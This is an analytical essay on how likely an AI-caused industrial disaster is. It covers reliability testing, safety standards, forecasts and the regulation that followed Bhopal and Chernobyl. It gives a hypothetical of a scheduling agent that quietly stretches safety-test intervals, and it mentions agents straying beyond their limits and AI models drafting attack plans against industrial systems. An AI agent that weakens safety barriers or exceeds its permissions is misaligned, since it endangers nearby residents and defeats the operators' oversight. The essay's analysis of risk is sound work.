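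- Each barrier can deal with the error. In the factory with two chillers, the shutdown system worked and still could not stop the reaction, so it deserved no credit at all.
- The AI's error rate is really 0.1 a year and stays there after updates.
- The thousand plants are alike. The average does not depend on whether they fail separately, but if they share a model, the releases may come together.

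Human operators also choose unsafe settings, so the starting figure is not an argument against AI. An AI that made half as many mistakes as the staff it replaced would halve every result in the table, as long as the barriers stayed the same.

### Why testing cannot prove very high reliability

A supplier might offer to test the AI until nobody needs the other barriers. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial. The chance that it survives n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

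(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, 300 trials without a failure give 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 trials. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000, at the same confidence level, takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one trial fails.

The rule applies to operating time as well as trials. To support the figure of one unsafe setting in ten years, a company needs 30 years of operation without an unsafe setting, or one year without any across 30 similar plants. The four years at Yokkaichi would be consistent with a rate as high as 0.75 a year, which would make every result in the table more than seven times worse.

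Ricky Butler and George Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, took the argument further in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Aviation regulators want failures that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flying hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 340 years.

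Butler and Finelli also rejected the usual shortcuts. Engineers can plot how failures become rarer as they fix faults and then extend the curve, but they have no data for the part where the claim has to hold. They can also run several different programs and use the majority output. Three programs that each fail once in a thousand hours would almost never fail together if their failures were independent, but nobody can assume independence, and measuring it would take as much testing as the shortcut was meant to avoid. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, through a million tests. Different programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

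Voting among AI models may not catch an error that most of the models share. The Bureau of Indian Standards text suggests using different teams, training data and sensors for the different models, which should help. But if none of the training data includes a certain kind of storm, all the models may get it wrong.

Cheap computing has weakened one part of Butler and Finelli's case. A thousand simulators, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would get through three billion hours in about four months. Testers can also make rare dangers more frequent in the simulator and correct for this in the results. But the results apply only to the simulator. The chemical factory's simulator never produced a runaway reaction, so a billion hours in it would have shown only that the AI was safe when no such reaction could occur. The count of test hours should also restart whenever the supplier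 changes the model.

The New Lines Institute (2026) concludes from similar concerns that companies will find it difficult or impossible to fit machine learning into safety-critical systems, because better benchmark scores carry no guarantee. That seems right for a shutdown system, but it is too pessimistic about ordinary control, because an AI behind good barriers does not need extreme reliability. Thirty plant-years of operation can support an estimate of one AI error in ten years, and a few hundred tests can support a failure rate of one in a hundred for a relief valve. If the failures are independent, an error that also gets past the valve would be expected about once in 1,000 years. Butler and Finelli's argument also applies only in part to the simple backup controller, since engineers can check its logic by mathematical proof instead of testing.

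### Standards and official guidance

Standards bodies have begun to adapt their rules to AI, but the rules are incomplete. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, mature safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it. The text proposes sorting AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I technology, such as a simple formula they can read, under existing standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no known methods would make Class III safe enough. The code libraries that a neural network runs on may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

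The text also grades how close the AI is to a safety function. Level A means the AI is part of the safety system, and Level B means engineers used AI to develop it. Level C means the AI is outside the safety system but can affect it, for example by changing how often it has to act. Level D means the AI is completely separate and cannot affect it. The AI at Yokkaichi seems to belong at Level C, since the interlocks are separate from it but have to act if it makes a mistake. The scheme allows a model to keep learning in service only at Level D. A water plant therefore could not let a dosing model keep learning, however much its accuracy improved, unless the model could not affect the safety functions.

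The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association expects the next edition in early 2027. The draft scope, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, covers Class I, and Class II when combined with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It covers Class III only for the hardware the software runs on. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the new specification will set requirements for AI inside safety functions, for ordinary safety functions that protect against AI, and for using AI to design either. Its volume of worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft in April 2026. Leaving out Class III is sensible, but much depends on who classifies each model, because suppliers have an incentive to argue for Class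 II.

In December 2025, CISA and its partners published voluntary guidance advising owners to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. If owners do use AI, the agencies recommend sending data out to it rather than giving it a permanent connection into the plant, and limiting its active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They also warn that current AI standards mostly suit office computing. The advice to keep a person involved conflicts with the closed-loop control that Aramco and ENEOS already use, where the savings come from adjusting valves without waiting for anyone. For those plants, the advice on limits and fallback is more useful.

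Nuclear regulators have been more cautious. The Canadian, British and American regulators set out shared principles in a paper that they describe as neither requirements nor guidance (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024). Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines* reports that the paper covers how to manage an AI system according to its autonomy and the consequences if it fails. Under this approach, a wrong answer from a document search at Diablo Canyon would call for much less protection than a wrong command to a pump.

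The regulators are also trying out the approach on examples. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international exercise on AI that monitors a nuclear plant in real time. In September 2026, the NRC held a public workshop that included technical questions about AI across the nuclear sector.

A review of American nuclear guides, published in Nuclear Engineering International, found that those on safety software are adequate for AI but may need additions. This looks optimistic because, according to the ISO/IEC work, many existing test methods become inefficient or useless for trained networks.

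In proposals published by Carnegie in December 2026, Pendleton and colleagues call on governments and companies, as well as engineers, to make AI in critical infrastructure meet the resilience standards that other technologies already have to meet. They want this done now, before it becomes too expensive to reverse course, and argue that investment in AI is strong enough to cover the cost. The point about timing is convincing, since a separate shutdown sensor costs far more to add to a plant that has to stop production than to include in a new one.

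They also point out that the grid increasingly depends on AI, while AI depends on electricity, water and telecommunications. A fallback must therefore work without the thing that has failed. An AI in a distant data centre cannot help to restart a grid if the data centre, or the line to it, has no power.

### Agents with no fixed boundary

All these barriers require someone to define what counts as unsafe. For a tank, the definition may be a maximum temperature, a maximum pressure and a minimum reserve of cooling. No such list exists for an AI agent that is told to reduce costs at a chemical company and may write to suppliers, reorganise shifts and edit software to do so.

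*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* responds to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who in 2021 criticised AI safety researchers for rejecting the practices of other engineering fields. Most safety engineering begins with a written specification, but almost nobody in AI safety is calling for one, according to the essay. Without a specification, a monitor has nothing to compare the agent's actions with. Automatic supervision is also sometimes not feasible, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, for example when decisions are highly complex.

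*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) recommends "bounded autonomy" for AI in critical infrastructure. It describes four modes of oversight and matches them to sectors by task complexity, risk level and the severity of consequences. It also warns that AI copes badly with cascading failures, which go beyond anything in its training. The most practical way to bound an AI agent is probably to limit its permissions. It could read plant data through a one-way link and submit changes that an engineer has to approve. Many safety controllers can be reprogrammed only after someone turns a key switch by hand, which an agent cannot do.

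Permissions do not solve the whole problem, because an agent can weaken barriers from the office. Suppose one that schedules maintenance at the plant with the AI-cooled reactor notices that the shutdown and relief systems have passed every yearly test, and moves the tests to every five years. The chance that each system fails when needed rises from 0.01 to 0.05, and the frequency of a release becomes

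0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000025 a year

or one in 40,000, which is 25 times the original figure. The agent has not touched a valve, and the only visible effect is a smaller maintenance bill. A rule that only the plant's safety engineer can change test dates would prevent this particular mistake, but somebody would have to realise in advance that a calendar was part of the safety system.

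## How likely an accident on this scale is

The calculated rate of toxic releases from the AI-cooled reactor ranged from one in a million years to one in a thousand years, depending on what the AI could access. Nobody has counted how many real plants resemble either extreme. Estimates of the overall danger therefore depend on general arguments and comparisons with past disasters, and the published forecasts contradict one another.

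### The argument that it is plausible

1. AI is entering systems that contain large hazards.
2. Its errors are hard to foresee.
3. The barriers against those errors are thin or share a weakness.
4. Competition shortens testing.

If all four are true, an AI error should sooner or later get past every barrier somewhere.

AI is entering hazardous systems slowly. It moves valves at a distillation column in Japan and a gas plant in Saudi Arabia, while the grid operators in Britain and California use it mainly for forecasts and advice. The consulting company Gartner overstates how far most power networks have gone when it writes, in *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026), that modern networks rely on AI to balance supply and demand in real time.

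The evidence that AI errors are hard to foresee is stronger, and even sceptics accept it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who doubt most predictions of AI catastrophe, give an example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis, so its test results partly reflected suspicions doctors already had. The controller in the factory with two chillers likewise did well only because its simulator was flawed.

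Some plants have weaker safety barriers than others. Bhopal's were mostly out of service, but many plants test and repair theirs. One poorly protected plant is enough for a disaster, so the worst sites matter more than the average. Having a person approve every AI decision may not help much, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect that person to end up approving decisions without properly checking them.

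The evidence about competition comes from AI companies and Boeing rather than chemical plant operators. ENEOS spent six months reviewing its AI controller's advice before letting the controller move a valve, and it faced no rival about to reach the market first. Its suppliers may be under more competitive pressure.

Even if all four premises hold, they lead only to an accident. It would reach the scale of Bhopal only if the plant also held a large hazard close to many people or provided a service that millions of people cannot do without, and most plants do neither.

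### The argument against it

1. Software contains no poison or fuel of its own.
2. Hazardous plants have shutdown systems that work independently of it.
3. Such plants adopt new technology slowly and under regulation.
4. Most AI failures are small, and people can undo them.
5. People, including saboteurs with simple tools, remain the larger threat.

Software can do harm through the equipment it controls, just as a control-room operator can. An accident in December 2005 at Taum Sauk, a hilltop hydroelectric reservoir in Missouri, involved no AI but shows how this can happen. The automatic controls kept pumping water into the reservoir after it was full because the level gauges had come loose and were reading low, and the backup sensors sat too high to react. The wall gave way and released about five million cubic metres of water. The flood swept a family of five out of their home, but they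 survived, and the campsite below was almost empty because it was winter.

Independent shutdown systems are a strong reason to doubt that an accident on this scale is likely, but they exist mainly in chemical and nuclear plants. Power grids instead have protective devices that disconnect generators and lines, which can spread a blackout. Systems can also seem independent when they are not, as in the factory with two chillers.

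Most AI failures on record have been small. The non-profit Globaia reports that a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists more than 14,000 AI incidents and hazards, and no AI accident has come near the thresholds for a Chernobyl or a Bhopal. Nearly all chemical leaks are small too, but a handful of accidents cause most of the deaths in hazardous industries, so a long list of minor ones is weak evidence about the worst. Whether people can undo a failure depends on what the AI was connected to, since they can restore a deleted file but not recover gas that has escaped from its tank.

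At the start of September 2026, saboteurs attacked a substation near Cologne, Germany, taking five generating units with a combined capacity of 4,200 megawatts offline. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) concludes that low-tech threats can do much more real damage than runaway AI agents, at least for now. This is right as an argument about priorities, but a large risk from saboteurs does not make the risk from AI errors any smaller. It is more reassuring that the wider electricity supply stayed stable. To cause a general blackout there, a wrong command from an AI would have to remove more capacity than the attack did, or remove it at a worse moment.

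### AI as normal technology

Slow adoption is the most important of the objections, and Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for it. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and argue that harm comes from using AI rather than inventing it, and that safety concerns slow its use wherever errors could do serious harm. Organisations try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. Accidents lose owners money, which gives them a reason to prevent them, and regulation can help where that incentive is too weak.

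The main evidence offered that the market punishes unsafe AI companies comes from self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the market, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence in California. Uber sold its self-driving unit after one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg. These three companies and Tesla are a small sample, and the market punished Cruise and Uber only after people had been hurt. That delay is tolerable if early accidents involve one car, but not if the first accident could release a tank of methyl isocyanate, as at Bhopal.

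Narayanan and Kapoor also respond to the fear of an AI arms race between countries. Countries did not race to build nuclear power plants the way they raced to build nuclear weapons, because an accident at a plant mainly harms the country where it happens. AI in a factory or a power grid is more like a nuclear plant in this respect. Their argument does not cover military AI.

The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, whose members expect AI to advance very fast. It argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption and that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious. Hospitals deliberate at length before buying prediction tools, but in a study the reply cites, 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their institutions. The reply concedes that industrial uses face more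 barriers, especially where they require new robots or rebuilt factories.

That concession covers AI that controls equipment, but not a technician who asks a chatbot on a phone which valve to open. Nobody would hold a hazard review for that, and the plant's managers might not know about it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in August 2024 generative AI accounted for at most 3.5% of American working hours, although 40% of adults used it. But hours of use are a poor measure of danger, because a technician can get a wrong valve number from a chatbot in a few seconds.

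*AI Is Not Normal Technology* disputes the logic instead, arguing that gradual effects would not make AI a continuation of past technologies, because the effects might be gradual only at first. This is a fair point about the long run, but it does not show that a chemical plant will soon let an AI agent control its valves.

A simpler reply is that normal technologies have disasters, as Derek Thompson notes in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson, a journalist who admires the essay but doubts its conclusion, includes an early period of "safety chaos" in his summary of how a new technology normally develops. Bhopal and Chernobyl were both accidents with normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor list American steamboats among the industries where companies once cut corners and regulation helped. In 1865, thirteen years after Congress had strengthened the steamboat safety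 law, the boilers of the overloaded *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and more than 1,100 people died. The captain had accepted a quick patch on a leaking boiler because he would have lost his passengers if he had waited for a proper repair.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow for exceptions to their argument, such as a race so intense that the usual incentives fail, or a company so large that its mistake does enormous damage before market pressure takes effect. Their argument gives good reason to expect few AI-controlled plants in the next few years, but less reason to expect that those plants will be safe.

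### Which accidents could be large enough

Past events without AI give a better idea of size than scenarios do. Blackouts have the most data. In August 2003 about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, most of them for less than two days. A software failure contributed. An alarm program at an Ohio utility had stalled, and for more than an hour the operators did not know they were losing power lines. A joint American and Canadian investigation put the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion, or very roughly $7 billion to $18 billion in today's prices. A similar blackout would have to cost six to fourteen times as much to reach the $100 billion threshold.

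The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the 2003 blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City. With eight million people and about 29 hours without power, that is

90 ÷ (8 × 1.2) ≈ 9 deaths per million people per day

The death rate was similar in Texas during the winter storm of February 2021, when about 20 million people lost power for an average of 42 hours. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, and an independent estimate was about 700. That is between 7 and 20 deaths per day for every million people without power, though many of the deaths were from cold or on icy roads. At ten deaths per million per day, a week-long blackout affecting 14 million people would kill about 1,000. This rate is rough, since it would imply about 300 deaths from the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, and early reports linked only about ten to it.

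A blackout that starts with a wrong command is unlikely to last a week, because operators can usually restart a grid within a day or two if its equipment is intact. Long blackouts tend to follow physical damage or a lack of fuel. In 2017, Hurricane Maria wrecked Puerto Rico's grid, and some areas had no power for most of a year. Researchers estimated 2,975 extra deaths there in under six months, but could not separate the effects of the power cut from those of the storm. To cause a week-long blackout, an AI error would have to destroy large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace, or repeatedly disrupt the restart.

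The table compares the candidates. The possible losses are judgements based on the past events, none of which involved AI.

| Accident | Possible deaths and cost | What must fail | Nearest real event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic release | Thousands of deaths; probably under $100 billion | Control, shutdown, relief valve and scrubber, at a plant with a large stock beside housing | Bhopal, 1984: 2,259 immediate deaths by the official count |
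| Reservoir or dam failure | Thousands of deaths or more below a large dam | Level sensors, control of pumps or gates, spillway and warnings | Taum Sauk, 2005: no deaths. Banqiao, China, 1975: at least 26,000, in a typhoon |
| Long blackout | Up to a few hundred deaths in two days; over 1,000 deaths and $100 billion after weeks | Grid control and protective devices, then the restart | Texas, 2021: 246 deaths and $80–130 billion, including storm damage |
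| Transport fleet failure | Tens to hundreds of deaths; tens of billions of dollars | Testing, staged release of updates and the means to stop the fleet | Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19: 346 deaths and about $20 billion in direct costs to Boeing |
| Water contamination | Tens of deaths and many thousands ill; under $1 billion | Treatment, sensors, laboratory checks and public warnings | Milwaukee, 1993: roughly 50–70 deaths, 403,000 ill and $96 million |
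| Financial stoppage | Few direct deaths; possibly over $100 billion | Main and backup payment systems at several large institutions, for days | Ireland, 1970: most banks closed for over six months, with little visible damage |

A toxic release and a dam failure are the accidents most likely to kill thousands of people, but each requires an unusual site. The damage from the other accidents grows over time, so they are more dangerous if people cannot quickly stop the AI or do its work themselves.

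A parasite passed through one of Milwaukee's water treatment plants while staff were struggling to find the right dose of a new chemical that makes dirt clump together. An AI dosing system could make the kind of mistake that caused the outbreak. Researchers later estimated that about 48,000 of the people who fell ill needed medical care, well above the threshold of 10,000 injuries, so the outbreak technically belongs in the same class as Bhopal. Few people would put it there, because most of the sick recovered fully. The threshold would work better if it left out short illnesses.

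Hinton's week without a financial system could cost a twentieth of a week's world output, but Ireland's experience casts some doubt on that estimate. During the bank closure of 1970, people paid each other with cheques that nobody could cash until the banks reopened, and shopkeepers and publicans judged whose cheques were good. The economist Antoin Murphy found that the economy had kept functioning. Improvising would be harder today, when many people carry no cash, but people would make some of the missed purchases the following week.

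### Attacks on utilities

Hinton expects an AI Chernobyl this year or next, and EconoTimes and other accounts describe it as an attack, so evidence about careless plant owners is mostly irrelevant to his forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that slow adoption does not protect against attackers, who can use a new model without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. They name power grids and hospitals among the systems with too little defence.

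Hackers are already attacking utilities. A wave of attacks hit American water systems in the summer of 2026, and US officials warned that the hackers were using a program written by AI. Water pressure changed in some towns, and officials advised people to boil their water as a precaution. At about the same time, hackers backed by Iran reportedly broke into a British power plant, which shut down for four days without affecting the national supply. The experts quoted in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) think AI has mainly reduced the time and expertise attackers need, rather than created new ways to break in.

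*AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a test of ten AI models that the security company Frenos reported in October. Three models produced a complete plan for attacking an industrial system in about 90% of attempts, and others did far worse. Frenos sells protection against such attacks and did not name the models. A plan also has to work on real equipment, where separate shutdown systems and hardware limits hinder an attacker as well as a faulty AI.

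Given these events, further disruption by attackers is very likely. They are weaker evidence for a disaster, because the damage so far has been closer to that of an ordinary burst water main than to Bhopal. The attacks are relevant to accidents mainly because they show how many control systems people can reach from outside. An AI agent that strays beyond its limits during a test could reach them too.

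### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the most careful forecast, made by a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Users of the website Metaculus also forecast AI accidents, including on a question by dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*. Users of Manifold bet play money on questions such as *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*.

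Researchers at MIT asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The policy institute RAND ran a forecasting site where users predicted whether a state-backed cyberattack using AI would cause significant disruption (*Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption*, RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2025).

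| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Date of forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | May–June 2026 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
| Metaculus | An event "precipitated by AI malfunction" with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Before 2032 | Late 2025 | 80% |
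| Metaculus | The same, with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage | Before 2032 | Late 2025 | 40% |
| Metaculus | An infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion, "widely attributed to an AI cyberattack" | Before 2025 | 2023–24 | About 1%; did not happen |
| Manifold | An incident caused directly by AI with $1 billion in damage, counting each death as $10 million | End of 2026, 2028 or 2030 | October 2025 | 25%, 54% or 71% |
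| MIT | Catastrophic harm, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Within five years | Late 2025 | At least 10% for each of 18 risks |
| Gartner | Misconfigured AI "will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country" | By 2028 | February 2026 | None given |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | An AI-enabled cyberattack by a state that disrupts critical infrastructure in a G20 country | Before July 2026 | Final forecast, mid-2026 | 4%; did not happen |

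Most of these events are much smaller than Chernobyl or Bhopal. Fifty deaths is fewer than in many single plane crashes. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel most often expected such events to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and less often from transport accidents. The panel's other question about AI disasters starts far above Bhopal's death toll, at the death of a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave that a 1% chance by 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses fast.

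The only forecast close to the right size is the 40% from Metaculus, and it is hard to reconcile with the panel's. The experts gave a one in four chance that their event, if it happens at all, happens by 2031, which implies a probability of about

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 0.16

by then. Any accident that kills 1,000 people also kills 50, and $200 billion is more than $100 billion. So the larger event cannot have a 40% chance if the smaller one has only 16%. The panel is more believable because its figure also agrees better with history.

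Since 1975, roughly a dozen technological accidents have killed at least 1,000 people or cost at least $200 billion, and most were ferry sinkings and dam failures. That is about one every four years, or 1.4 in the six years the Metaculus forecast covers. A 40% chance of at least one AI disaster in those six years corresponds to an average of about 0.5. At that rate, AI malfunctions alone would cause more than a third as many disasters of this size as all other technology does, though they have yet to cause one. That could happen, but AI would have to spread into hazardous systems far faster than it has so far.

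The same history allows a crude estimate. Suppose AI controls 1% of the world's hazardous systems over the next ten years and is as safe as the equipment or people it replaces. The expected number of disasters involving AI would then be about 0.024, which means a chance of just over 2% of at least one. If AI were ten times as dangerous, the chance would be about 21%. The 1% is a guess. Ferries and old dams in poor countries are among the last places to get AI, which makes the estimate too high, but faults that hit many sites at once could make it too low.

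The MIT figures are alarming if one takes them literally. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 0.85

They are certainly not independent, and some of the harms, such as the collapse of privacy, are not physical. The method may also have inflated the numbers. According to MIT FutureTech, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and people who are unsure tend to put a few points on every level. The scale also fits industrial accidents poorly. Bhopal's death toll would make it "severe" rather than catastrophic, and a $50 billion loss falls between two levels, since one ends at $10 billion and the next begins at $100 billion.

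Gartner's prediction comes closest to describing an industrial accident. Its analyst Wam Voster blames a future failure on "a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal", and the company gives the example of a model that misreads ordinary electricity demand as instability and cuts off power to whole regions. Gartner does not say how long the shutdown would last or how many people it would affect, so a twenty-minute blackout could count. Gartner also sells advice on preventing such failures.

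*Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a comparison of questions on the two websites, found that Manifold users gave a 55% chance of an AI disaster with at least 1,000 deaths before 2029 and a 56% chance of one with at least 10,000. These forecasts are inconsistent, because any disaster with at least 10,000 deaths also has at least 1,000. Fewer than 15 people had bet on each question.

### Why a clean record is weak evidence

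The RAND question set a low threshold of a two-hour outage or a $1 million loss. The forecasters were right that this would not happen before July 2026, but within two months officials were describing attacks on water systems that might well have qualified. Half a year without an event was weak evidence about the next quarter.

The problem is much worse for disasters. The United States and the European Union together regulate more than 20,000 sites as major chemical hazards. If the world has averaged 50,000 such sites over the past 50 years, that makes 2.5 million plant-years, in which Bhopal was the only toxic release that killed more than 1,000 people. If AI made such a release a hundred times more likely, there would be one per 25,000 plant-years. By the rule of three, it would take 75,000 plant-years without a disaster to rule out that rate, or 750 years if a hundred plants used AI.

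The record so far is therefore consistent with AI being a hundred times as dangerous as the controls it replaces, and equally with AI being safer. A clean record is evidence against predictions of a disaster every year, but it will provide evidence about common faults, such as wrong doses and unnecessary shutdowns, long before it provides any about rare ones. It may also make AI look safer than it is, because the first plants to use AI tend to have careful engineers and a simple task.

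### When an accident counts as an AI accident

Even after a disaster, people may not agree that AI caused it. In *What could small scale disasters from AI look like*, someone trying to write a forecasting question about AI accidents asked for examples. One respondent suggested the 737 MAX crashes but was unsure how much AI the aircraft's software contained. That software, MCAS, followed a few fixed rules and did not use machine learning. If MCAS counts as AI, then AI had already contributed to 346 deaths by 2019.

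Estimates of how likely such an accident is depend on which definition is used. The OECD, as quoted by Globaia, counts harm to which AI "directly or indirectly" leads. According to *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, the large Metaculus questions exclude accidents due to human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the AI. The Manifold question's creator would count a case in which people were supposed to check the AI and did not, but the question excludes ordinary software bugs and simple models built for one purpose. Another Manifold question, *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI systems*, requires AI to be the primary cause, in the sense of legal or moral fault.

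Three of the four definitions would probably miss the kind of AI accident that engineers most need to prevent. Suppose the factory with two chillers had poisoned the town beside it. The accident would meet the OECD's definition, because the AI had switched off the chiller. It would probably not count on Metaculus, because managers had not held a hazard review. It would probably not count for the first Manifold question either, because the controller only cooled a tank. A court would probably blame the company, so the accident would also fail the test of primary cause.

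Software that AI helped to write is harder still to classify. A commenter on Manifold suggested that a chatbot might have written the faulty CrowdStrike code. There is no evidence for this, and the question's creator was reluctant to blame AI for code that a person had reviewed and submitted. As AI writes more software, almost any computer failure will involve code that AI helped to write, including failures that would have happened anyway.

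Sometimes the question has no definite answer for a single event. If AI makes a certain kind of accident r times as frequent, the share of those accidents that would not have happened without it is

(r − 1) ÷ r

If AI raises the frequency of accidents by half, r is 1.5 and AI's share of the accidents is one third. As with the cancers after Chernobyl, there may be no evidence of which cases belong to that third. Comparing many plants with and without AI would reveal the increase, but only for accidents that happen often enough to be counted.

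Good records of what the AI read and ordered would settle some cases, but not all. Chernobyl left detailed records, but the IAEA's advisers took six years to revise their view of who was to blame.

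## Whether a disaster would bring regulation

An unnamed chief executive cited by Stuart Russell thinks governments will regulate AI only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. People who write about AI risk call such a disaster a "warning shot" if the world can recover from it. Past disasters did bring new rules, but the strict ones often took seven years or more. Governments have also regulated some dangerous technologies before anyone died from them.

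### What followed Bhopal

Americans had reason to worry after Bhopal because Union Carbide's sister plant in West Virginia stored the same chemical. In August 1985 that plant released a different toxic chemical, and about 135 people went to hospital. Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986, 22 months after Bhopal. The act required companies to tell local emergency planners which hazardous chemicals they stored and to report how much they released each year. New Jersey and Philadelphia already had similar laws, and Bhopal helped to make such rules national. The act set no limit on releases, but the prospect of publicity had some effect. In 1988, before the government had published the first figures, the chemical company Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90%.

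Rules on how to run a plant took much longer. In November 1990 Congress ordered the workplace safety regulator, OSHA, to write a process-safety rule for workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write one to protect people living near plants. It also created the Chemical Safety Board to investigate accidents, but the board did not open until 1998 because it went without funding for years. By 1990 Bhopal was no longer the only reason to act, as an explosion at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, had killed 23 workers the year before.

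OSHA's rule already applies to some uses of AI. Plants that hold enough of a listed chemical must review any change to their technology, equipment or procedures before making it. If the factory with two chillers were such a plant, its managers would have broken the rule by installing the AI controller without a hazard review.

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers founded the Center for Chemical Process Safety in 1985 in response to Bhopal. The center writes guidelines for companies, including the standard guide to layers-of-protection analysis.

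In India the government took over the victims' legal claims and demanded more than $3 billion from Union Carbide. It settled for $470 million in February 1989, and the company's share price rose on the news. Divided among the 555,000 people whom officials eventually counted as injured, that is about $850 each before interest. The Supreme Court of India defended the settlement, saying that the victims needed help quickly and a trial could take decades. Critics object that nobody consulted the victims, that the sum was based on far fewer victims than officials later recognised, and that most waited until the 1990s for any payment. The settlement also ended the criminal cases, which the court revived in 1991. In 2023 the court refused the government's request for more than $1 billion extra. The critics have the better case, because such a small payment gives other companies little reason to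 spend money on safety barriers.

### After Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. It sends engineers from other companies to inspect and rate each plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the operators cooperated because an accident at any one plant could close them all. But INPO repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, and little changed until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty.

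The Soviet government told no other country about the Chernobyl accident for two days, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout first. Within five months governments had adopted a convention that obliges countries to report such accidents. They could move that fast partly because the IAEA had issued voluntary guidelines on reporting in 1985. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which sets general duties for running reactors, did not come into force until ten years after the accident. It has no penalties and relies on countries reviewing each other's reports.

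| Accident | Change | Delay | How far the accident explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal, 1984 | Industry safety centre, 1985 | Under a year | Almost entirely |
| Bhopal | Right-to-know act, 1986 | 22 months | Largely, though local laws came first |
| Bhopal | OSHA process-safety rule, 1992 | 7 years | Partly; the Pasadena explosion also mattered |
| Bhopal | EPA rule to protect neighbours, 1996 | 11 years | Partly |
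| Bhopal | Chemical Safety Board opens, 1998 | 13 years | Partly |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | INPO, 1979 | 9 months | Almost entirely |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Notification convention, 1986 | 5 months | Almost entirely |
| Chernobyl | World Association of Nuclear Operators, a global peer-review body, 1989 | 3 years | Almost entirely |
| Chernobyl | Convention on Nuclear Safety in force, 1996 | 10 years | Partly; the Soviet collapse raised fears about old reactors |

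The quick changes created industry bodies or made people share information, while requirements to run plants differently took much longer. If regulation after an AI disaster in 2027 followed the timetable of OSHA's rule, binding rules for plants would arrive in 2034.

Congress is no faster today, even when the cause of an accident is fairly clear. An airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. Negotiators agreed only in November 2026 to require equipment that shows civilian pilots where nearby aircraft are, and they were still arguing about military aircraft (Funk, 2026, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*).

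### Is a disaster necessary?

Taken literally, the executive's claim is false. Biologists and the US government agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1976 without any accident. Congress passed a liability law for nuclear power in 1957, when the first commercial reactors were still under construction. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, before AI had caused a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

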